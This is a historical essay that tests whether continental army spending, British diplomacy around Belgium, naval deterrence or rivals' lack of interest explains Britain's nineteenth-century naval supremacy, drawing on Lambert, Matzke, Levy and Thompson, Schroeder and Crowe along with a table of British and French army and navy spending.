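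A rival that wants only sea denial may not need a great fleet. Mines, torpedoes and coastal guns cost much less than battleships and can make a coast dangerous for them. German planners hoped for years that the British would attack their coast and lose enough ships there for the German battle fleet to fight on even terms. According to MacKay and colleagues, Britain spoiled this plan by blockading from a distance, with its main fleet at Scapa Flow in the Orkneys. German merchant ships could not get out past Scotland, even though cheap weapons could keep the Royal Navy away from German harbours. An army's cost therefore matters much more to a state that wants to use the oceans than to one that wants only to protect its ports.

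Finally, ministers and parliaments set both budgets, and a popular naval programme could win money that the generals wanted, so the army was not always funded first. Politicians also argued over how large an army the frontier required, which made the "minimum" partly a political decision. Politics could also limit the navy for reasons unrelated to the army. When Germany designed its answer to *Invincible*, the first British battlecruiser, the navy minister Alfred von Tirpitz wanted a cheap ship that nobody could mistake for a battleship. MacKay and colleagues explain that he feared endangering his campaign in the German parliament for money to build dreadnoughts.

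## The case that Britain shaped the European balance itself

British diplomats helped decide which neighbours the continental powers had to guard against. Lambert (2025) argues in *No More Napoleons* that British ministers arranged a stable settlement in 1814–15 and then upheld it for most of a century, if necessary by threatening to send a small army.

Lambert calls the first part of this work "ordering", a term from political science, and the second part offshore balancing. Ian Yeates, in a review of Lambert's *No More Napoleons*, associates ordering with the Concert of Europe and balancing with the navy, which kept Britain safe from invasion and protected its trade. Lambert calls the whole practice the "Wellington System", after the Duke of Wellington, who won at Waterloo and later served as prime minister and commander-in-chief. According to Graham Goodlad (2025), in another review of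 the book, the British attaché and journalist Charles Repington coined the phrase in 1900, and no historian took it up before Lambert. Wellington had been dead for almost fifty years by 1900, and Repington wanted to revive the policy against Germany. The phrase is therefore poor evidence that ministers in 1840 or 1870 thought they were following a system.

### Antwerp and the settlement of 1814–15

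Antwerp lies well inland on the Scheldt, a river that reaches the North Sea opposite the English coast. In Peter Moore's interview *How the Victorians Defended Britain with Andrew Lambert* (2025), Lambert says that nowhere else in north-west Europe could a large invasion fleet assemble out of range of naval gunfire. Napoleon built a fleet there, though Lambert doubts that he seriously meant to invade, because France did not command the sea and sending 100,000 men across it would have invited Austria, Prussia and Russia to attack. The second reason is the distraction thesis applied to a single decision. Even so, the threat kept most of Britain's field army at home.

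In a letter of November 1813 (Webster, 1921, *British Diplomacy 1813-1815*), the foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, wrote that leaving Antwerp's arsenal to France would almost impose on Britain "the charge of a perpetual war establishment". He called the arsenal's destruction essential to British safety and offered to pay the allies for any ships they took or destroyed there. Lambert claims that Britain had already removed the threat in 1809, when it landed 40,000 troops at Walcheren and wrecked the naval base at Flushing, but Castlereagh evidently still saw a threat in 1813.

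Britain's allies cared less about Antwerp. That same month, the Austrian and Russian ministers offered Napoleon peace if France kept to its "natural limits", the Alps, the Rhine and the Pyrenees. This would have left France with Belgium and Antwerp. Holland was to be independent, with its exact frontier to be negotiated. The British envoy, Lord Aberdeen, helped to frame these terms and wanted them to be as acceptable to Napoleon as possible.

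Castlereagh accepted the offer as a basis for talks, provided that the Rhine frontier was changed enough to make Holland and Switzerland secure. In December the cabinet gave him leverage by deciding that Britain would return the colonies it had conquered only in exchange for security on the continent, especially in Holland and the Low Countries. Britain would also withhold a £5 million subsidy until the allies made suitable commitments, above all about Holland and the Iberian peninsula. A memorandum gave the aim as "a maritime as well as a military Balance of Power", with Spain and Holland as independent naval powers. Under the peace of May 1814 France gave up Belgium, and Antwerp became a purely commercial port. The allies then joined Belgium to Holland in a single kingdom under a Dutch king friendly to Britain.

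Lambert's argument is most convincing here, because the allies had been ready to accept a different result and Britain used colonies and money to change it. But Britain could not dictate the outcome, and Castlereagh conceded that if the allies insisted on an imperfect peace, "we must submit". Napoleon helped him by failing to accept the terms promptly. The allied armies, most of them Russian, Austrian and Prussian, then invaded France, which allowed the allies to demand more.

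Giving Prussia land west of the Rhine burdened France's budget more than closing Antwerp did, because France lost only a naval base at Antwerp but now had a military power as a neighbour. William Pitt the Younger had proposed the transfer to Russia in 1805 as a way to block French expansion. In April 1813 Castlereagh told his envoy there to remind the tsar of the plan, and the Congress of Vienna carried it out. The Rhineland later became one of Europe's great industrial regions, which helped Prussia to unite Germany. If Britain deserves some credit for the balance of 1815, it also deserves some blame for strengthening Prussia, which later upset that balance.

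### Belgium becomes neutral

In September 1814 Wellington, then ambassador in Paris, planned how to defend the new arrangement. His priorities were Antwerp, the Scheldt and then the rest of Belgium, and he relied on allied armies and a new line of forts. At Waterloo he held Napoleon with British, Hanoverian, Dutch and Belgian troops until the Prussians arrived. Lambert says that Britain's allies afterwards expected Wellington to return with an army if France invaded Belgium again.

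The first version of the barrier lasted only fifteen years, until the Belgians rebelled against Dutch rule in 1830. Wellington, by then prime minister, began the negotiations that made Belgium a neutral state. His government fell that November, and the Whig foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, did most of the bargaining before the five powers signed the guarantee of 1839. French troops entered Belgium in 1831 to help it against the Dutch, but left after Palmerston insisted. Russia was busy with a revolt in Poland, so Britain was probably the main restraint on France. The episode supports Lambert better than some of the more famous ones.

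The change of government matters because Lambert describes one policy running through the century. The historian Jeremy Black (2025), in StrategyPage's *Book Review*, thinks Lambert finds too much continuity. Black says Lambert relies on Wellington's long life and Lord Liverpool's long ministry, and plays down differences between governments and occasions. A speaker in the Commons debate of 1 August 1870, recorded in Hansard, made a similar point with some sarcasm. The Belgian guarantee, he said, came from leading Liberals in the age of "peace, reform, and retrenchment", not from Pitt or Castlereagh.

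Lambert allows for some of this in an interview about *No More Napoleons*. He says the system worked best under the Tories, because Whigs and Liberals would take more risks with security to save money, but that Palmerston understood it and kept it going. Ministers of both parties wanted France out of Belgium, so the aim at least was continuous, but the method changed a good deal, from a fortified kingdom with a friendly king to a neutral state protected by a promise. Black also doubts that the aim was as old or as constant as Lambert suggests. France conquered Belgium in 1744–48, and in the early eighteenth century the British talked more about Dunkirk than about the Scheldt.

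### The Rhine crisis of 1840

The crisis of 1840 began in the eastern Mediterranean, where Mehmet Ali, the ruler of Egypt, had taken Syria from the Ottoman sultan. France sympathised with him, but in July Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed to make him give most of Syria back. Isolated and humiliated, French politicians talked of crossing the Rhine. According to Lambert, King Frederick William IV of Prussia then asked Wellington to command his armies, and the duke accepted with the British government's approval. He would have taken about 25,000 men to southern Belgium and fought at the head of a coalition, as in 1815. Lambert thinks Wellington's name alone was enough to deter the French.

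The prospect of Wellington leading the German armies is unlikely to have made France back down. France already faced four great powers, and the German armies would have defended the Rhine with or without Wellington, who was 71. King Louis Philippe did not want a war either, and in October he parted with his belligerent prime minister, Adolphe Thiers. Prussia's request for Wellington does show, however, that it valued British help.

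Goodlad objects more broadly, doubting that British intervention could have made a difference at any point after 1815. Most of the British army was defending the empire, so there were never enough troops to tip the balance against a determined continental enemy. He recalls Bismarck's joke during the Danish crisis of 1864 that he would send the Prussian police to arrest any British soldiers who landed on the Baltic coast.

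Lambert could reply that Britain never meant to fight alone. Barritt and Bosbotinis (2025), reviewing *No More Napoleons*, quote him as calling offshore balancing a "strategy of relative weakness". To an ally, 25,000 men were a sign that British money and a naval blockade would follow. Goodlad's objection is therefore weaker for 1840, when Prussia was ready to fight France, than for 1864, when no other great power would fight for Denmark. But if a British army was useful only alongside a much larger one, the system worked only when a continental power already shared Britain's aims.

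Lambert also argues that Wellington did not really fear a French landing during the invasion scares of the period, but encouraged alarm to get a trained militia that could guard Britain while regular troops went to Belgium. Parliament approved the militia in 1852. Goodlad asks why, in that case, Wellington also campaigned for far more coastal fortifications than Britain ever built. Perhaps he wanted both an expeditionary force and a safe coast, which would mean he did fear invasion to some extent.

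### Gladstone's warning in 1870

When France and Prussia went to war in July 1870, the British press published a draft secret treaty between them that would have let France take Belgium. According to Hansard, a questioner in the Commons noted on 5 August that both governments had more or less admitted the draft existed. The prime minister, William Gladstone, offered each side the same treaty, under which Britain would help it defend Belgian neutrality if the other side violated it. Bismarck had agreed by 5 August, Hansard records, and his ambassador had signed by 10 August. France signed the next day. The treaties were to last for the war and a year afterwards, after which Belgian neutrality would again depend on the 1839 guarantee alone.

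Lambert calls this a revival of the Wellington System. He says Gladstone mobilised 50,000 troops and a naval force to secure Antwerp, and warned Paris and Berlin that Britain would be at war with either country if its army crossed the Belgian border. The Spectator reported at the time that the government had asked for £2 million and 20,000 additional men. The troop figures may differ because the 50,000 could have included men already serving. Even so, Britain was hardly in a strong position. According to Hansard's *supply army estimates*, a critic complained that the government had cut the army by 24,000 men in nineteen months, a loss that the 20,000 additional men would not have fully replaced.

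Gladstone was also less blunt in public than Lambert suggests. The Spectator reported that he avoided a clear declaration and said that Europe "did not now admit a stringent theory of guarantees". He preferred a "secured neutrality", backed by strong defences. A week later, The Spectator praised a more stirring speech, in which he said that the absorption of Belgium would sound the knell of public right in Europe. His treaties went further than his speeches by committing Britain to fight.

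Both armies stayed out of Belgium, but neither had much reason to enter it. Bismarck gave the Belgians a written assurance, which he called superfluous because the treaty already bound him, according to a 1914 speech by the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, reproduced in The Lonsdale Battalion. Bismarck also had strong reason to keep Britain neutral. France might have been tempted to take Belgium if it had won, but its defeat at Sedan in early September removed the danger. Gladstone's warning was sensible and took little effort. It may have made the Belgians safer, but nobody can tell whether it would have stopped an army that wanted to invade.

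Britain did nothing to prevent the Franco-Prussian War. The historian B. H. Abbott, in an extract in Bloomsbury's *The Liberal government and foreign affairs*, thinks that it could perhaps have done so only by committing itself to intervene on one side. Gladstone wanted to protest when Prussia prepared to annex Alsace and Lorraine, but most of his cabinet would not support him. While Britain protected the Belgian coast, Prussia unified Germany, which was the greatest change in the European balance between 1815 and 1914.

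### The missing decades

*No More Napoleons* covers the years from 1870 to 1914 in one of its fifteen chapters (pp. 426–454). Goodlad calls the subtitle slightly misleading for this reason. Black complains of a "bolt from 1870 to 1914" and wants a proper treatment of 1871–1904, though he considers the book important on the decades up to the 1850s.

The distraction thesis is easiest to defend for the years after 1871. Lambert says that British anxieties about Belgium eased at that point and returned by 1900, when the German emperor had begun to build a fleet. In the years between, France, Germany and Russia armed heavily against one another. Britain helped to limit Russia's gains from the Ottoman Empire in 1878, but Bismarck did far more than any British minister to arrange the alliances of those years. Britain did little to manage the rivalries, which continued and grew more expensive.

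Lambert regards 1914 as the year in which Britain abandoned the system. In 1907 Britain had organised an expeditionary force of five divisions, which he says was ready to defend Antwerp. In August 1914 the government sent the force to support the French army instead. Antwerp fell, and Germany used Ostend and Zeebrugge as bases for attacks on British shipping. But five divisions might not have saved Antwerp from an army as large as Germany's. Lambert also believes that forceful diplomacy and a naval demonstration might have kept Germany out of Belgium. That seems unlikely, since Germany's war plan depended on going through Belgium to defeat France quickly.

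### Matzke's three crises

The American historian Rebecca Matzke makes a different case for British influence in *Deterrence through Strength* (2011), arguing that other states held back because they feared the navy. Critics, including Graham, have long questioned both how peaceful the Pax Britannica was and how much of the peace was due to British power, as Ross (2012) notes in a review of the book. Matzke studies three crises between 1838 and 1846. Nofi explains in *Book Review* that Matzke thinks the wars that did not happen matter most in judging a policy of deterrence, so she looks at how people in France and the United States reacted to the prospect of fighting Britain.

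In North America, Britain and the United States disputed the borders of Maine and Oregon, and some Americans were helping rebels in Canada. *Pax Britannica* (McGrath, 2014) describes how Britain reinforced its ships on the Great Lakes and off the Pacific coast. The American navy was small and mostly abroad protecting trade, and politicians in Washington knew that Britain could blockade or attack their main ports. The two countries settled the Maine border in 1842 and the Oregon border in 1846. American leaders took British sea power into account, but they had other reasons to compromise. Neither government wanted a war, Britain gave up part of its claim, and the United States was already fighting Mexico when it signed the Oregon treaty.

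The navy failed to deter the Opium War of 1839–42 but helped to win it. Matzke argues that the Chinese emperor did not know what British warships could do, partly because agreements with the East India Company had kept the navy out of the South China Sea. This is plausible, but it makes her theory difficult to disprove, because whenever deterrence fails she can say that the other government did not understand British power. The war showed that a fleet could coerce a distant empire with weak coastal defences, but it does little to explain why France or Russia did not challenge Britain in Europe.

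The Syrian crisis of 1839–41 is more relevant, because France had a serious navy. British ships and Ottoman troops, with little help from the other powers, drove the Egyptians from the coast and took the fortress of Acre in November 1840. Palmerston said that France could no more think of opposing Britain in the Mediterranean than of conquering the moon.

This was the same crisis that led to the threats on the Rhine. Lambert attributes French restraint to Wellington's reputation, and Matzke attributes it to the fleet. A supporter of the distraction thesis would point to the German armies across the Rhine. France faced all three at once, so the episode cannot show which mattered most. The capture of Acre did not decide the matter, because Thiers had left office a few days earlier, but British ships had been attacking the Syrian coast since September.

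Nofi adds that if Britain had fought either France or the United States, the other might have joined in. The navy could probably have handled either alone, but a war with both would have been much harder. Britain's safety therefore depended partly on its enemies not joining forces, as it did in Salisbury's day.

Critics have also asked whether eight years can represent a century. McGrath, a retired American naval officer who admits to a bias towards books about sea power, thinks they can. He points to the Black Sea campaign of 1854, the squadron Disraeli sent to Constantinople in 1878, and Lincoln's wish to fight "one war at a time" during a dispute with Britain in 1861. These examples give his view mixed support. Russia went to war in the 1850s despite the British fleet, and Lincoln was fighting a civil war on land. In 1878 Russia's army was exhausted and Austria was also hostile. Naval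 deterrence seems to have worked best when the opponent also had trouble on land.

### Managing a balance or benefiting from one

If Britain managed the European balance rather than merely benefiting from it, it must sometimes have changed the outcome of events on the continent. The best evidence is a case in which Britain wanted one outcome, the continental powers were ready to accept another, and Britain got its way. The negotiations over Antwerp in 1813–14 and the French withdrawal from Belgium in 1831 both fit this description. In 1840 Britain wanted what Prussia and Austria wanted anyway, and in 1864 it disagreed with them and failed to get its way. It hardly tried to influence the outcome in 1866 or 1870–71, apart from protecting Belgium.

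Britain's spending also suggests that it did less to manage the balance as the century went on. A government that is managing a balance should make more effort when the balance is in danger. The cabinet was prepared to give up colonies and pay £5 million in 1813, but it was cutting the army in 1869 and early 1870, when France and Prussia were close to war. Britain did help to manage the balance, mostly before the 1850s and in the Low Countries, where its ships and money had the most effect. Later in the century, it is better described as benefiting from the balance than managing it.

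McGrath goes further than Lambert and says that Britain aimed to keep France's attention divided between its army and its navy. Castlereagh's papers of 1813 suggest that Britain had narrower aims, which were to remove a dangerous base, contain France and reduce the cost of defence. Prussia's presence on the Rhine may have absorbed French money that could have gone into ships, but British ministers did not necessarily plan it for that reason.

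Some British policies may even have reduced the military demands on Britain's rivals on land. A neutral Belgium protected France's northern frontier as well as the Scheldt, so France could guard that frontier with fewer troops. The British ministers Lambert describes also wanted a calm and inexpensive Europe, but a calm Europe would have left France and Russia with more money to spend on their fleets.

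Lambert's argument is therefore largely compatible with the distraction thesis. It explains where some of the land commitments came from, and it contradicts only those versions in which Britain stood apart from Europe and was lucky. He also adds one cause unrelated to army budgets, which is that a French fleet of any given size was less dangerous without Antwerp. Matzke's argument conflicts more with the thesis. If France built fewer ships because it thought it could never catch up with Britain, cutting its army would not have produced a much larger fleet. Her cases cannot establish this, because in the only one that involved a European naval power, France also faced a possible war on the Rhine.

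## The case that rivals had little reason to challenge Britain at sea

The distraction thesis assumes that Britain's rivals wanted bigger fleets than they had. If they did not, the cost of their armies explains little.

The American political scientist Christopher Layne describes a "seemingly ironclad rule" of modern history, by which the other great powers always balance against a hegemon (a state that dominates the rest) and defeat it. Levy and Thompson think this rule fits Europe's land powers but not sea powers. On their view, Britain's long supremacy at sea needs no special explanation, such as enemies who were too busy on land.

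### Coalitions on land and at sea

Levy and Thompson treat Europe and the oceans as two separate systems, each with its own leading power. They examine how often other great powers formed coalitions against the leader over the last five centuries, and how large those coalitions were. Coalitions formed often in Europe. In the earlier *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) add that great powers regularly combined against a land power that came close to dominating Europe, but left weaker leaders alone. They did not regularly combine against sea powers that came comparably close to dominating the oceans.

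Levy and Thompson find that coalitions against the leading sea power were fewer and smaller when naval power was more concentrated. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. This suggests that states did not fear a dominant navy the way they feared a dominant army, since such fear should have produced larger and more frequent coalitions as the leader's share of naval strength grew.

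Britain had about 45 percent of Europe's ships of the line in 1830. Salisbury forecast that it would have about 36 percent of the armoured battleships of the five main European navies in 1894. If the pattern holds, a coalition against Britain was more likely in the 1890s, with naval power less concentrated, than in the 1830s. France and Russia did ally in the early 1890s, but mainly because they feared Germany, so whether their alliance counts as a coalition against Britain is a matter of judgment.

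Levy and Thompson argue that a large continental state has more to lose to an army than to a navy. A victorious army can annex a province or occupy the capital. Blockades, lost colonies and halted trade are painful, but such a state usually survives them with its territory intact. Austria fits this argument well because it had a short Adriatic coast, no overseas empire, and far more to fear from the Prussian army than from the Royal Navy. France fits it less well because it had colonies, a large overseas trade and two coasts that British ships could reach.

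Coalitions sometimes formed against a leading sea power. France, Spain and the Dutch all fought Britain during the American War of Independence, when France had no war on land. Levy and Thompson claim only that such coalitions were much rarer than those against leading land powers.

Levy and Thompson's link between concentrated naval power and small coalitions is weaker evidence than it seems that other states were content with British supremacy. A coalition can achieve less when the leader is far ahead, so the same pattern could appear if states resented that supremacy but saw no hope of overcoming it.

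The alliances with the leading sea power are open to a different doubt, because states often made them out of fear of a neighbour's army. Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, gives two examples in *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907), which he wrote for the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey. From 1885, he says, Bismarck repeatedly pressed Britain to side with Germany, Austria and Italy, because he dreaded a combination of France and Russia. Twenty years later, when Germany was threatening France over Morocco, the French asked for a British alliance in case of a German attack.

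The two explanations are hard to separate. Germany and France had little reason to challenge Britain at sea partly because they had so much to fear on land. Their rivalry may have protected Britain by changing what they wanted, apart from its financial cost. A supporter of the distraction thesis can therefore accept most of Levy and Thompson's findings, but would have to stop describing the thesis as purely about money.

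### Blagden's objections

David Blagden challenged the study in 2011 in the same journal, *International Security*, and Levy and Thompson replied. According to the University of Oxford's *David Blagden publishes debate on alliance theory and sea power*, he argued that the behaviour they describe owes as much to geographical insularity as to naval strength. Other states may tolerate a leading island sea power, whatever the size of its fleet, because water separates its army from their territory.

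Britain's history cannot separate the effect of being the leading naval power from the effect of being an island, because Britain was both throughout the century. A test would need a leading sea power with a land frontier, such as the Dutch Republic, or an island with a large army and a modest fleet. Levy and Thompson could answer that an island's rulers will usually spend their money on ships, so insularity and naval strategy are parts of the same cause. That is reasonable for Britain, but it does not help predict how Europe would have reacted to a supreme German navy. If fleets alone alarm nobody, Germany's neighbours should have accepted such a navy as calmly as they accepted Britain's. If the Channel and Britain's small army reassured them, they should have feared a German fleet much more than a British one of the same size.

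Blagden also asked whether building up arms, known as internal balancing, should count as balancing, since Levy and Thompson counted only alliances. Of the objections, this one matters most for the distraction thesis, which is about why rivals did not build larger fleets. Germany built its battle fleet between 1898 and 1914. A count of alliances misses this challenge, because Germany remained allied to Austria and Italy, as it had been since 1882, and no new coalition formed against Britain.

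Counting alliances is still reasonable, because a treaty usually makes clear which state the signatories have in mind. The purpose of a new battleship is harder to identify. France might order one to counter Britain, to counter Italy, or to replace a rotting ship. Russia needed ships against the Ottomans and later against Japan. Counting every new ship as balancing against Britain would greatly overstate the amount of balancing.

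The alliance evidence is useful here because treaties cost little. The expense of an army can explain why a state has few ships, but not why it has not signed a treaty. If France, Russia and Germany had all badly wanted to end British supremacy, the obvious step for three governments short of money was to pool the fleets they already had. By Salisbury's figures, they would have had 115 armoured battleships between them in 1894, against Britain's 77, but they never combined their fleets.

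The continental powers' failure to combine against Britain may reflect unwillingness to challenge it, but after 1871 it may also reflect the hatred between France and Germany. Quarrels on land can therefore explain the lack of treaties against Britain as well as the lack of ships to challenge it. The case for unwillingness is stronger before 1871, when France and Russia shared no frontier and disputed no territory with each other, yet formed no lasting combination against Britain.

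Blagden's remaining question was whether coastal defences count as balancing against Britain. Forts, mines and torpedo boats cannot win command of the sea, but a government that buys them may well be responding to another country's navy. If they count, Europe balanced against Britain more than a list of alliances suggests, and did so through sea denial, the cheapest means available. This gives Levy and Thompson some support, since it suggests that continental governments cared much more about keeping the British away from their ports than about who ruled the Atlantic. But a state that wanted an ocean fleet and could not afford one would have bought the same guns and mines. Many coastal forts also faced neighbouring states. A battery on Germany's Baltic coast, for example, was at least as useful against Russia as against Britain.

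### Restraint and recovery after 1815

Historians of diplomacy offer another explanation for why nobody challenged Britain, which applies mainly to the first half of the century. In *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914*, Paul Schroeder (2000) seeks to explain peace because, he argues, it always has a cause, whereas wars sometimes just happen. No great powers fought each other between 1815 and 1854, or between 1871 and 1914. Abbenhuis (2019) notes that Schroeder called the Vienna settlement of 1815 the most successful peace treaty of all time.

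Schroeder describes the settlement as a dual hegemony, British in western Europe and Russian in the east, and does not think a balance of power kept this peace. Britain and Russia were stronger than Austria, Prussia and France, and much harder to attack, so the other three could not have balanced against them. They tolerated this because the two leading powers seldom used their strength and left room for lesser spheres of influence. *The Legacy of the Wars for the International System* (2022) quotes the French archbishop Dominique de Pradt, who made a similar point in 1819 when he wrote that "two colossal powers" had risen over Europe. He thought other states could hold out against them only through a permanent league, which never formed. According to the same chapter, most historians in recent years have followed Schroeder's view of the settlement.

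Schroeder argues that governments held back because twenty years of war had taught them that conquest did not bring security. They still competed for influence but stopped trying to eliminate each other. When one stepped out of line, the others normally brought it into a conference and pressed it to keep to the treaties, a practice he calls "grouping".

Schroeder explains the crisis of 1840 very differently from accounts that rest on Wellington's reputation or the British fleet. France had wanted to join Britain in protecting the Ottoman sultan and in leading the Concert against Russia. Britain chose to work with Russia instead, and France reacted out of wounded pride. Its war preparations were largely a bluff, and Austria and Prussia helped it to back down with honour. Schroeder also points out that France directed these preparations against Austria and Prussia. France was angry with Britain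 but threatened the Rhine, which suggests that even then it considered its army more useful than its navy.

Spain's American colonies offer a more direct test, because a European army could reach them only by sea. The continental monarchies sympathised with Spain and disliked republics, but they never intervened to stop the colonies from winning independence. Schroeder gives the British navy part of the credit but says the main reason was that the monarchies made no serious effort. However, they may have made no effort because of the navy. A minister who knows that British ships can stop his transports will not plan an expedition, and he will leave few papers showing that he wanted one. Unwillingness would be a stronger explanation if one of these governments had rejected the idea for reasons unrelated to Britain.

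Patrick O'Brien, an economic historian, attributes the lack of a naval challenge in the same years to postwar recovery. The wars left Britain's economy, finances and navy in far better condition than anyone else's. Continental governments had to rebuild their economies, tax systems and armed forces, and France had to rebuild its monarchy as well. They did not welcome British leadership, and they hoped that recovery would restore a balance that could check any British ambition to exploit their weakness.

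O'Brien and Schroeder both describe governments that did not challenge Britain, but in O'Brien's account those governments wanted to check Britain and could not yet do so. Schroeder explicitly rejects exhaustion as the reason states accepted the settlement. The length of the peace supports him, because a peace caused by exhaustion should have weakened as revenues recovered, and this one lasted almost forty years. For fleets, though, O'Brien may have the better explanation, because a navy takes much longer to rebuild than a treasury.

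O'Brien also identifies a cause that predates 1815, Britain's ability to tax and borrow on a scale that no continental government could match. This allowed the state's real spending on its army and navy to grow about fifteenfold between 1688 and 1815, while the economy grew threefold. A rival with peaceful land borders but a poor tax system would still have struggled to build a great fleet. Koyama and colleagues identify another obstacle, the high fixed costs of naval warfare. A historian's conclusion that a state was unable to compete does not by itself confirm the distraction thesis, because weak finances or a late start could also have kept its fleet small.

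Schroeder's account of a long peace is also a problem for the distraction thesis. If competition on land was as mild as he says, the great powers should have had more resources to spare for their navies between 1815 and 1854 than before or after. A supporter of the thesis can reply that they still needed their armies in peacetime, but this treats the rivalry as a background condition, which makes it harder to say what evidence would count against the thesis.

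### Crowe's fear of a general coalition

Levy and Thompson treat toleration of a leading sea power as normal, but Crowe thought in 1907 that Britain had to earn it. He believed sea power was more potent than land power because it makes a maritime state the neighbour of every country with a coast. Such a state naturally inspired "universal jealousy and fear". Britain was a small island with few trained soldiers and depended on imported food, so it could not hold out for long if the rest of the world combined against it.

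Crowe's remedy was to keep British policy in line with what most other countries wanted. He thought they wanted independence most, so Britain should oppose any state that threatened the independence of others. In practice this meant opposing whichever power or group was strongest at the time, and Crowe wrote that Britain was driven to this almost by a law of nature. After independence, he thought, countries most wanted to trade freely, so a free-trading Britain with a supreme navy alarmed them less than a protectionist power with the same navy would have done. He believed that every country would prefer to rule the sea itself, but would rather Britain did so than any other rival.

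Crowe was describing his own country to his own minister, and the description is flattering. His point about trade also fits only part of the period. Britain kept high duties on imported grain until 1846 and restricted foreign shipping until 1849, yet no coalition formed against its navy in the thirty years before those changes. Free trade may have made British supremacy easier to accept later, but it cannot have prevented a coalition in the 1820s. Crowe's point about independence is stronger. Britain had no army that could conquer a continental great power, and it usually opposed countries that might try, so other governments had some reason to believe that the British fleet did not threaten their survival.

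He did not think they would trust Germany in the same way. If one state had both the greatest army and the greatest navy, he wrote, the rest of the world would have to combine to get rid of it. His argument is close to Blagden's point about geography, but he made it a century earlier. On this argument, Britain's small army, which was possible because the fleet kept the country safe, also made that fleet tolerable to other states.

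Crowe's list of Britain's quarrels with Germany contains evidence for and against this case. In the 1880s Germany acquired South-West Africa, Togoland, the Cameroons, part of New Guinea and a large part of East Africa without having a great fleet. Crowe says Britain gave way because it was in difficulties over Egypt and Central Asia and its navy was then comparatively weak. Bismarck had encouraged both sets of difficulties to keep Britain at odds with France and Russia. Britain had also earlier declined to take most of this land. A government that could get colonies in this way had little need to pay for battleships, as one would expect from Levy and Thompson.

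By Crowe's account, Britain had met practically every known German demand by 1907, but Germany was still building a fleet. He compared the concessions to paying a blackmailer, who always comes back for more. Whether or not the comparison is fair, the German fleet is a problem for the argument that rivals left Britain alone because it threatened nothing they valued. If that were so, Germany should have been among the most contented. Crowe thought that German merchants and politicians resented finding that Britain, France and even the Netherlands counted for more overseas than Germany did. On this view, British sea power could offend German pride without threatening German territory.

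A dominant navy can also interfere with trade. During the South African War of 1899–1902, Britain claimed the right to search neutral merchant ships for contraband and bring them before a British court. Germany protested, and Britain in practice gave way. Wilhelm II then urged his people to speed up the building of an overwhelming fleet, arguing that only the lack of one had kept Germany from defending its interests more drastically. He wanted support for an expensive programme, so his account is hardly neutral, but it shows that German leaders could present British supremacy as a practical grievance even when no British troops had come near German territory.

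Crowe advised Britain to outbuild the German fleet without trying to limit it. He argued that any attempt to dictate its size would only make the Germans more determined, but that they might give up the race as hopeless if Britain laid down two ships for every German one. Had this worked, Germany would have stopped building even though its leaders still wanted a great fleet and could pay for one. An observer who looked only at the size of the fleet would have wrongly concluded that Germany was satisfied.

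### Telling unwilling from unable

A government might have had a small navy because it did not want a larger one, because its army had used the money, or because it expected Britain to outbuild it. The first two explanations are easier to tell apart when the government had a quiet frontier and spare revenue, especially if it had recently had a quarrel with Britain that more ships might have won. If it still spent the money on something else, it probably did not want to compete. A government that thought the race was hopeless might have settled for torpedo boats and coastal guns, or looked for an ally with a fleet.

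Russia's defeat by Japan in 1904–05 came close to testing whether danger on land governed naval spending. It made Germany's eastern frontier safer and took away much of the support that France had relied on against Germany, while neither country's economy changed much. If the theory were right, the navy's share of the defence budget should have risen in Germany and fallen in France. The test is imperfect because France had settled its colonial disputes with Britain in April 1904, which gave it less reason to build ships in any case, and *Dreadnought* made battleships more expensive for everyone in 1906.

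The programmes that governments considered and then rejected are probably better evidence, because somebody usually had to give a reason. If a naval minister asked for battleships and the cabinet agreed that the country needed them, but the money went to the war minister for the frontier, then army spending limited the fleet. If the admirals advised against building because Britain would only build more, then the British lead deterred them. If nobody asked for a great fleet even in a rich year with quiet frontiers, then there was probably little interest in having one.

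## Did army spending hold back the French and Russian fleets?

If army spending held back the French and Russian fleets, their naval spending should have fallen when threats on land grew and risen when they eased. French naval spending roughly followed this pattern for some years after Prussia's victory in 1870–71. Between 1815 and 1848, debt and revolution explain the size of the French fleet better than land rivalry does. Between 1858 and 1862, France had fairly secure frontiers and built ironclads as fast as it could, yet Britain still built more. The explanation partly fits the 1880s, and there is too little evidence on Russia to conclude much.

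### Spending and ships, 1820–90

The table gives spending in millions of pounds, with French sums converted at 25.2 francs to the pound. It counts ships of the line afloat in 1820 and 1830, finished steam-powered ships of the line in 1858, and first-class ironclads in 1882 and 1890.

| Year | British army | British navy | French army | French navy | British ships | French ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
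| 1820 | – | – | – | 1.8 | – | 49 |
| 1830 | – | – | – | 3.3 | 82 | 33 |
| 1858 | – | 9.2 | – | 5.3 | 29 | 29 |
| 1869 | – | 9.4 | – | 6.5 | – | – |
| 1882 | 15 | 10.3 | 24 | 8.8 | 24 | 17 |
| 1890 | 17.6 | 15.6 | 22 | 8.0 | 26 | 20 |

The French figures for 1820 and 1830 come from Shipscribe's *The French Navy, 1816-1859*, where Stephen Roberts lists naval spending for every year. Figures for later years come from Inhwan Oh's *An Interactive Theory of Power Projection* (2024), which reprints data from the political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson and from John Beeler, a historian of Victorian naval policy. The British army figure listed for 1882 is for 1880, and the French army figures cover only the ordinary budget. Both works concentrate on Britain and France, and the comparison for Russia is based on its ships.

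The sources sometimes differ widely. For 1859, Roberts puts French naval spending at 207 million francs, and Modelski and Thompson put it at 293 million. For 1885, Modelski and Thompson give 309 million and Beeler gives the equivalent of about 198 million, while the historian Theodore Ropp says the navy's budget fell to 172 million. The French navy ministry had long paid for colonies as well as ships, and France was fighting China in 1884–85, so some totals may include colonial and war costs that others leave out. Changes over several years are therefore safer evidence than any single figure.

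Ship counts also have problems. Modelski and Thompson (1988) warn in *Rules for Counting Warships, 1494–1860* that even vessels classed as "ships of the line" can be hard to compare. SafeSeas' *Power at Sea*, which describes a newer dataset, stresses how greatly designs varied between 1865 and 1879.

The table also shows that Britain's army, though small by continental standards, cost about 40 percent more than its navy in 1880.

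### Debt and revolution, 1815–48

France came out of the Napoleonic Wars bankrupt and had to pay the victors an enormous indemnity before their troops would leave. In April 1814 it had 104 ships of the line afloat or under construction. By August it had 73, mainly because it had surrendered ships in ports and yards outside its new borders. By late 1819 it had 58, since most of the others were too rotten to be worth repairing. In 1817 the navy estimated that at the current rate the whole fleet would disappear in ten years.

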